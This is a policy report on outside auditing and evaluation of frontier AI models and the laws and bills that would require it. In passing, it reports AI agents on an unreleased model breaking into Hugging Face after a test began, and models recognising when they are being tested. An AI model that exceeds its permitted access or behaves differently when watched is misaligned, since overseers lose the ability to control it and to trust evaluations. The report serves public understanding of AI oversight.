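In the example, an assessor who thinks of splitting up jobs could report the result without worrying about the company's next contract. But the fund gives the assessor no way to discover the unpublished trial. Koivula and Tlaie say that assessors need sufficient access, a protected channel for reporting interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate. They do not say who would have the power to impose them.

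The companies would still supply the money. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to set up the fund and provide its first capital. To limit the companies' influence, an independent nonprofit would run it, with advice from civil society and industry. The contribution formula also helps, because a company could not pay less after a bad report without visibly breaking the rule. But a company could still leave the fund. Plants in Gujarat could not opt out so easily, because the regulator could close any plant that failed to submit an audit. The fund would need similar legal backing to keep companies contributing after a damaging report.

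Rotating assessors limits how friendly they become with the company, but each new assessor has to learn its systems from the beginning.

### Verifiers who compete for customers

In another group of proposals, the state sets safety outcomes and licenses private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to certify that companies achieve them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets", and to Dean Ball, who calls his version "private governance". Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation, and several American bills and one state law have since adopted versions of the design. Supporters argue that private verifiers are closer to the technology than any agency and can update their standards faster because they compete with one another.

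*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article by a member of Fathom, compares verification to crash-testing a product rather than auditing whether a company kept its word. That approach suits the weak claim because the verifier would attack the filters itself and count how often it got through, without needing to see the company's tests.

The company would be able to pick a lenient verifier. Suppose one licensed organisation charges $400,000 and tests with single messages, and another charges $900,000 and also tests with jobs split across several messages. The company knows from its own trial that it would fail the second test, so it hires the cheaper organisation and gets its certificate. The stricter verifier loses business and may relax its tests. AI Frontiers makes this conflict of interest its main objection to the design. The problem can become severe,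 as it did in Gujarat's audit market, where prices fell below the cost of doing the work.

Supporters can reply that the state would take away a lenient verifier's licence, and that a bad reputation would make its certificates worth little. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that, even in Gujarat, auditors with a reputation for accuracy earned higher prices, but the reward was too weak to prevent many false passes.

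Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that verification should be compulsory where the stakes are catastrophic, which it takes to include cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over AI, and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. Fathom concedes that a competitive market suits the voluntary part better than the compulsory part, and leaves open whether there should be one verification organisation or many. With only one, the company in the example could not shop around. But a single licensed body that every frontier company must satisfy would be very close to a regulator.

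### Could the state do the checking itself?

A state that licenses verifiers has to be able to tell when one is lenient. To find out that the cheaper organisation had missed the split-up jobs, government staff would have to try splitting up jobs themselves. If they can do that, the state could send those staff straight to the company. On this argument, private verifiers add a conflict of interest without reducing the expertise the state needs.

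Verifiers might still reduce the number of staff a government needs. Suppose a country needs 30 audits a year and each takes four people six months. The government would need 60 full-time staff to do them all, but only 12 to repeat one in five, the proportion that engineering colleges checked in Gujarat. Those 12 would have to be as skilled as the verifiers, but a government may find it easier to hire 12 such people than 60. It could also ask someone else to repeat the tests, as the Gujarat researchers asked the colleges.

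Brundage and colleagues add that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to adapt as quickly as the industry. The group also does not want one institution to hold all the power over AI. It proposes that governments set minimum standards, supervise the auditors and punish negligence.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine American auditing systems, covering products such as aircraft, medical software and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and claims were expensive to verify. The most advanced AI meets all four conditions. The paper therefore recommends that public bodies take a direct part in tests that need deep access to a model. Private auditors under public oversight should do most checks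 of company governance and security, as well as tests with ordinary access. The paper estimates that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of staff.

This concedes much of the objection, because the state would do the checking where errors do the most harm. The evidence is limited, though, because Stein and colleagues recorded who does the auditing in each industry but not how well it works. They describe public bodies as heavily involved at every stage of aircraft certification, yet Boeing's own employees did most of the checking on the 737 MAX.

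In *On the US AI Safety Institute*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in 2025, Ball also argued that the federal government needs a robust capacity to test whether AI systems could help malicious people cause catastrophes. He was defending an institute that had nearly lost its staff after a White House memo suggested that agencies consider firing recent hires, a group that included almost everyone there. The institute avoided the cuts, but the episode is a reason to have some evaluators whom a new administration cannot dismiss.

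### Insurers as checkers

AI Frontiers would replace licensed verifiers with compulsory liability insurance. A company could still look for a lenient insurer, as it could a lenient verifier. But if the model turned out to be dangerous, the insurer would have to pay the claims, while a verifier would keep its fee.

In the example, suppose criminals try to use the model for 1,000 attacks a year, and each success costs its victims $100,000. If the filters stop 99 per cent of attempts, ten succeed and the claims come to $1 million. If they stop 60 per cent, 400 succeed and the claims come to $40 million. An insurer who believed the published figure would charge far too little, so it would have good reason to ask for every trial the company had run and to hire its own testers. Its contract could also let it refuse to pay if the company had hidden a trial. This works only if victims can trace an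 attack to the model and the law makes the developer pay. Koivula and Tlaie also think that insurance would need strong liability laws to support it.

The main objection is that insurers do not understand the risk well enough to price it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers cannot see which models their customers run, how the customers govern them, or whether the safeguards they describe exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed verification methods that would have let them make customers safer. Standard forms that exclude AI risks from business policies took effect in January 2026, according to Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*. Google has arranged AI cover through Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re, but such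 deals are still exceptions.

CSIS's argument is mainly about the businesses that use AI, which are too numerous for an insurer to inspect closely. But there are only a few frontier developers, and if they could not operate without insurance, an insurer could demand access to their records before offering a policy. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audits would give insurers the data they need, and want research into having insurers pay the auditors. Auditors would then work for a firm that loses money when an audit is wrong.

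This approach works less well for catastrophes. Suppose a policy pays out at most $1 billion. If one model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 billion of damage and another has the same chance of causing $100 billion, the insurer expects to pay the same for both and has no financial reason to examine the second more closely. Insurers would probably be good at checking for frequent, moderate harms such as the attacks in the example. Fathom's division would account for this limit, because it leaves ordinary harm to voluntary verification and insurance but makes verification compulsory for catastrophic risks.

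### Evaluators and effective altruism

All these designs need people who understand frontier AI and have no reason to favour the companies. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the top companies. Critics have also singled out evaluators, including people at METR, for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members think advanced AI could cause human extinction.

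Some of the ties between reviewers and AI companies are personal. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, spent three years at OpenAI, one of the companies METR reviews. She left in 2022 partly because she thought a neutral outside body should test models, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*.

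One criticism is that loyalty to a movement that fears catastrophe would make an evaluator exaggerate the danger, and the other is that friendships at the companies would make her play it down. METR's record does not clearly support either suspicion, since it accepted Anthropic's low risk ratings but criticised the evidence for them. An evaluator's affiliations matter little when anyone can repeat the test, but much more when the public has to take her word, as it does for METR's heavily redacted study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models.

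Reviewers from outside this circle would have different conflicts of interest. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients, but it has an interest in pleasing its government customers. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did assess each other's systems in 2025, but Curi reports that some people think fierce competition makes wider peer review unlikely. Rivals have an incentive to find faults in each other's models, but also to learn each other's trade secrets.

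### Small nonprofits and very large companies

Most evaluators are nonprofits funded by donations. METR's donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, as well as Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which have roots in effective altruism. It also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. METR refuses payment from AI companies and says it also cannot accept donations from employees of frontier companies. Its policy used to be looser. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes said METR was open to donations from individual employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

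AVERI accepts money from current and former employees of AI companies below executive level. Brundage said these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That may well be true, but employees often own shares in their company, and an auditor's findings may affect the value of those shares.

Donations avoid the conflict of interest that spoiled the Gujarat audits, but make an evaluator dependent on its donors. In October 2026 one grant-maker, Coefficient Giving, gave the research group Epoch AI $22.7 million, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. Accountants face limits on how much of their income can come from one client, and small nonprofits would find it hard to meet a similar limit on income from one donor. Donors can also lose interest, so donations are a poor basis for a permanent system of checks. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University,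 told CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that the problem, "as always, is money", and that evaluators need a viable business model.

The companies are much richer than the evaluators. METR raised $71 million in commitments in six months, less than a thousandth of the $100 billion that the biggest spender among the top AI companies was investing when Koivula and Tlaie wrote. Some tests also need expensive material. One evaluator told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that, to test responsibly whether a model can exploit secret software flaws, his team would have to buy information about such flaws. Each costs $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments bid for them too. Six would cost as much as an audit at Brundage and colleagues' lowest level. When he raised the problem with a frontier company,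 it suggested that the model could look for new flaws on the open internet.

More money would not quickly produce more qualified people. METR had 20 employees in March 2024. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had 21 to 50 employees, that Apollo Research had 15 to 20, and that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, including those at government institutes. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role it does not understand.

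He also warns that evaluators who work inside a company make friends there and then find it hard to be critical. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called such placements "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Paying evaluators through a pooled fund or an insurer would not prevent this, because the pressure comes from colleagues rather than the payer. The Gujarat experiment did not test this problem, since its auditors spent about three days a year at each plant.

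As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest that someone who has recently left an AI company could work on a narrow technical part of an audit but could not lead it. In the example, a former employee might be the only person who knows the unpublished trial exists. Under this rule, she could help the auditors test the filters, but someone else would decide what to write about them in the report.

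## Laws, pledges and government evaluators for outside review of AI

Anthropic and OpenAI gave METR access voluntarily. In late September 2026, NPR reported that no law required AI companies to have outsiders evaluate their models. By then, several American states, the European Union and the White House had addressed outside review in their laws or agreements, and in early December Congress had three stronger proposals before it. The value of these measures depends on whether a company must have a reviewer, who chooses the reviewer, what the reviewer can see, who receives the findings and whether a bad result can delay a release.

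### Describing reviewers and having to have them

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which has to describe how the company uses third parties to assess those risks. When the company releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. A company that used none can comply by saying so. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives nobody the power to block a model's release.

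New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a similar rule. As Schwab points out in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, the act does not specify who is qualified to assess a model, and it gives no regulator a right to the results.

Companies can meet these laws' requirement on outside review in very different ways. One could give an evaluator six months, its internal logs and private interviews with staff. Another could pay a consultant to spend two days reading a summary. A third could write that it relies on its own employees.

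Companies can also break the law by departing from their own frameworks. If the first company promises a yearly outside test and skips one, it violates the law. The third company can't commit this violation because it has promised nothing. Schwab argues that this rewards companies for promising little.

Requiring developers to describe their reviewers still has some use. The furnace buyer in the economists' model could treat silence as bad news, and these laws require every large developer to give an answer about its reviewers. But a reader must also be able to tell the six-month review from the two-day one, and a company can describe both as independent assessment.

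California's governor asked for expert advice on AI policy in September 2024. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) named third-party evaluation as one of the main ways to make the industry more transparent, and called for legal protection, or "safe harbors", for evaluators. They also noted that legislators in Illinois and New York were considering annual outside audits. New York's final law did not include them. Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the new state rules.

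A compliance audit checks whether a company does what its own framework commits it to. The last chapter described a company whose filters stopped 99 per cent of single dangerous requests but far fewer jobs split across several requests. If its framework promises to test with single messages and to release the model only when the filters stop 95 per cent, an auditor can truthfully confirm that the company complied. The Nimrod's auditors likewise checked whether the authors had followed the procedure.

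Schwab also wants assessors to repeat the company's tests of what its model can do, attack its safeguards, and judge whether the framework could manage the risks. Schwab considers this last task arguably the most important and the hardest, because no authoritative standard exists for judging a framework.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act requires companies to test general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations does. Companies can use their own staff for the tests. According to NPR, the Act recommends outside evaluation but does not require it.

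The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, goes further. A company can sign it to show that it complies with the Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, and to include the evaluators' available reports in what they send to the Commission's AI Office. The company picks the evaluators. It can skip outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. Because the field has only a few hundred specialists, companies might often have honest grounds for using the second exception. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show by other means that it complies.

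The Commission's powers are stronger than any in the American state laws. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to demand access to the model, including its source code. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can send it a formal alert about a dangerous model. The Commission can then order the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

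Here the Commission chooses the reviewer and can act on the findings. Rather than checking models routinely, it steps in when a company's information is inadequate or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Companies do not have to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety agreement that Trump called "almost a constitution", according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026). The companies' pledges included working with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

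SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to deadlines the White House set in December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same day. The milestones CNA lists don't cover what the auditor may see or publish, or what happens if it finds a fault.

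The White House announced the deadline four weeks in advance. OpenAI already counts its November agreements with assessors towards the accord, and Anthropic already works with METR. A company without an assessor would have to find one over Christmas, in a field that Fathom's chief executive, speaking to NPR, estimated at a few dozen organisations worldwide. The company could more easily hire a large consultancy that has never examined a frontier model, and this would satisfy the pledge.

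| Instrument | Must a company have outside review? | Who picks the reviewer | Access the reviewer can insist on | Who receives the result | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No, it must describe any it uses | The company | None | The public, in summary | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, it must describe any it uses | The company | None | Nobody is entitled to it | No |
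| EU AI Act | No, but the Commission can evaluate a model | The Commission | The model and its source code | The Commission | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes for signatories, with exceptions | The company | Enough for the tests | The AI Office | No |
| White House accord | Pledged, not required | The company | None among the reported milestones | Not among the reported milestones | No |

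### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first of the three federal proposals, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in July 2026. The bill contains both kinds of rule. One clause, much like California's, requires a developer to publish how it uses a third party to assess its risks. A later clause requires the developer to hire a third party every year to audit whether it follows its framework. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, but the developer chooses the auditor and can pay it.

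This duty covers companies that, over the previous three years, had revenue of more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department to assess whether their framework is adequate. If the company with the weak filters were large enough to be assessed, it could therefore pass its audit and still fail its assessment.

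The assessors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, taking into account the size and probability of both. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so on a literal reading the model passes. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of an AI safety case set a much stricter limit, below one in ten million a year.

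The bill's rule on losing a licence is better designed. If a model that an organisation has verified turns out to be inadequately protected, the government must revoke the organisation's licence, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give verifiers good reason to put their doubts in writing, a reason QinetiQ lacked when it signed off the Nimrod safety case. But the rule only has an effect if somebody discovers the inadequate protection, and the verifier is the one most likely to know about it.

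The bill also lets the government raise the thresholds for computing power and spending but not lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, those models will fall outside the law, and only Congress could extend it to cover them.

The July version let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The June draft instead let a verifier report a product it found too dangerous, and a state or federal attorney general could then ask a court to block it, according to the Washington Examiner article. Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

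Trahan has since rewritten the bill without Obernolte, though the two are still talking. The original would have barred states from imposing new audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers. The revision would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Trahan published a summary of the changes on 19 November but had not released the full text ten days later, so the details of the July version may not last.

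### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act draft

Two stronger proposals appeared in the first week of December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with the revised FRONTIER Act. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who does the reviewing | What can hold back a model | Status on 4 December 2026 |
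|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private auditors and licensed verification organisations | A government order, with no binding federal safety standards | Introduced in July, revision outlined in November |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release without government approval | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Discussion draft released on 2 December |

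The proposals differ most on what happens when a model's safety is uncertain. Under the July version of FRONTIER, a company could go ahead unless the government showed that a catastrophe was imminent. Under MONITOR, a company could not release a model until the government approved it, as is the convention for safety cases in other industries. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, so some of this control may already exist without a statute.

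The SAFE draft would give evaluators the most access. Government evaluators would test models both before companies used them internally and before release. Regulators could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require a minimum of human oversight over AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws.

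Hashim and colleagues think the bill's biggest problem is delay. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the law passed. If Congress passed it in June 2027, government evaluators would not be working inside companies until about the end of 2028.

None of the three bills is likely to become law this year, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in January, when Democrats take control of Congress. AP expects some Republicans to help, but notes that Trump has objected to anything that might hold the industry back.

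Someone must also have the power to act on a reviewer's findings. Miranda Bogen, who runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). She points to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. Her objection applies fully to the state laws and the accord, but less to MONITOR and SAFE, under which a bad result could keep a model off the market.

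### The governments' own evaluators

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute is part of the science ministry and in 2025 had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, far more than most outside evaluators. The government created it without legislation, so it has no power to demand access to a model, and it tests what companies agree to show it.

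The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department and also formerly an AI Safety Institute. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. METR alone raised seven times that amount in commitments in six months. A bill to establish CAISI in law, which the House science committee approved unanimously, would give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million.

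CAISI also works through voluntary agreements. By May 2026 it had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026). Hatheway objects that CAISI describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government and concentrates on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He concludes that CAISI's evaluations may be rigorous but are not independent of industry influence.

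The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does not depend on AI companies for money, as a hired auditor does, but a company that disliked its conclusions could stop sharing models. Few companies would want to refuse a government that buys their products and could make it harder for them to do business. That pressure depends on who is president, though, and an evaluator with a legal right of access would not need it.

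A weak evaluator would also undermine any law that relied on it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) concluded that a proposal to make companies submit models to CAISI before release would constrain them only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. It also suggested that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessments might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

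Brundage and colleagues estimate that a high-level audit costs several million dollars a year. If each cost $4 million, auditing five developers would take the whole $20 million budget in the pending bill, leaving nothing for CAISI's other work. A budget of $100 million would comfortably cover the audits, if the government could find people to do them. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that testing experts can easily earn more in the private sector. He wants to bring them into government for "tours of duty", but people on short tours would have the same conflict of interest as the engineers on leave in the proposed congressional technology office.

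The Washington Examiner article gives a different reason for using private verifiers. The tests that would show a system is safe do not exist yet, so more money for CAISI alone would not produce them, and competing organisations might develop them faster. This argument is a problem for the FRONTIER Act, which the article supports. Under the Act, an official must find that every element of a verifier's plan is adequate to ensure acceptable protection against catastrophe before licensing it. If nobody knows when a system has had enough testing, no official can honestly make that finding.

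### Models the regulator has not heard of

Most of these rules take effect when a company releases a model. But a company may use its best models internally for months before releasing them, or never release them, and a regulator cannot review a system it doesn't know exists. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model that had not been released.

Two days after OpenAI disclosed that break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran responded by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut off a powerful system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others and incidents that happen outside structured testing. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased model,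 so the bill might not have applied to it.

Some rules do cover companies' internal use of AI. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The July text of FRONTIER would require a company's framework to cover decisions about internal use. In both cases, the company writes the account, and the reader has no list of models to compare it with.

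The EU requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached, or will reach, the threshold for systemic risk. Regulators would then know about a model before anyone could buy it. But the requirement applies to providers, meaning companies that put models on the market, so a company that kept a model for its own use could argue that it did not have to report it.

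A bill from Representative George Whitesides would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems are developing their successors and let federal evaluators request companies' internal figures on AI-driven development, according to his office. Evaluators could then ask about the speed of research even when no new model had appeared, though they would still have to know which figures to request.

One remedy would be to adapt Berger's order that the pipeline companies list their studies. Each AI developer would have to register every model above some threshold, including those it never meant to sell, soon after training began. Schwab proposes a similar rule, under which a computing threshold would trigger an outside assessment before training. A register costs little, but a regulator would need another way to check that it was complete, such as evaluators inside the company or protection for employees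 who report an omission. The SAFE draft's evaluators would be well placed to notice a missing model.

### The case against compulsory review

The most serious objection to making outside review compulsory is that nobody knows how to do it well. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that AI lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. Their co-author Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems become more complex, and called testing many interacting agents "a mess". Models' ability to recognise tests adds to the problem. A law could then make companies buy certificates that mean little, and the public might trust those certificates, as the Ministry of Defence trusted QinetiQ's signature.

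Supporters reply that without outside review, the same immature tests would be run only by the company. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that evaluations are among the best evidence available about safety. Reviewers can also be useful without a test that proves a model safe. METR, for example, found errors in Anthropic's reports by reading documents and asking questions. This is a stronger argument for requiring companies to give reviewers access than for requiring them to get a passing grade.

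Cost is a weaker objection for the companies these laws cover. A developer that only just met FRONTIER's lower threshold would be spending about $333 million a year on AI. An audit at Brundage and colleagues' lowest level costs at most $600,000, or about 0.2 per cent of that. For companies over the higher threshold, an audit costing $5 million a year would take a similar share. In the industry's most prominent estimate, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption. That figure rests on the association's own assumptions and does not isolate the cost of audits.

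A paper that Bogen co-wrote raises a related worry about "regulatory moats", rules that big companies can afford and smaller rivals cannot. The thresholds reduce this risk, since a start-up would not have to hire an auditor until it had spent $1 billion. The largest companies could still shape the standards to suit themselves.

Each outsider with access also increases the risk of a leak, and stolen model files could be more dangerous than the flaws a reviewer might find. The July text of FRONTIER therefore requires secure channels for reports and protection for trade secrets. Reviewers who work on the company's premises and computers, as METR does at Anthropic, create less risk than those who take material away. But a law that brought in dozens of new auditing firms would increase the risk, which is a reason to limit deep access to a few reviewers.

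Delaying a release hurts companies, and at present they avoid delay by giving evaluators very little time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days, had to narrow its work, and got only four. A voluntary standard for evaluators suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

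If a company released six models a year and waited 20 business days for each, it would spend 120 of about 250 working days waiting. Few companies would accept that while competitors moved faster, which is an argument for applying the same rule to all of them. The wait would be much shorter if evaluators already inside the company could start before training finished. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators are rushed because the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.
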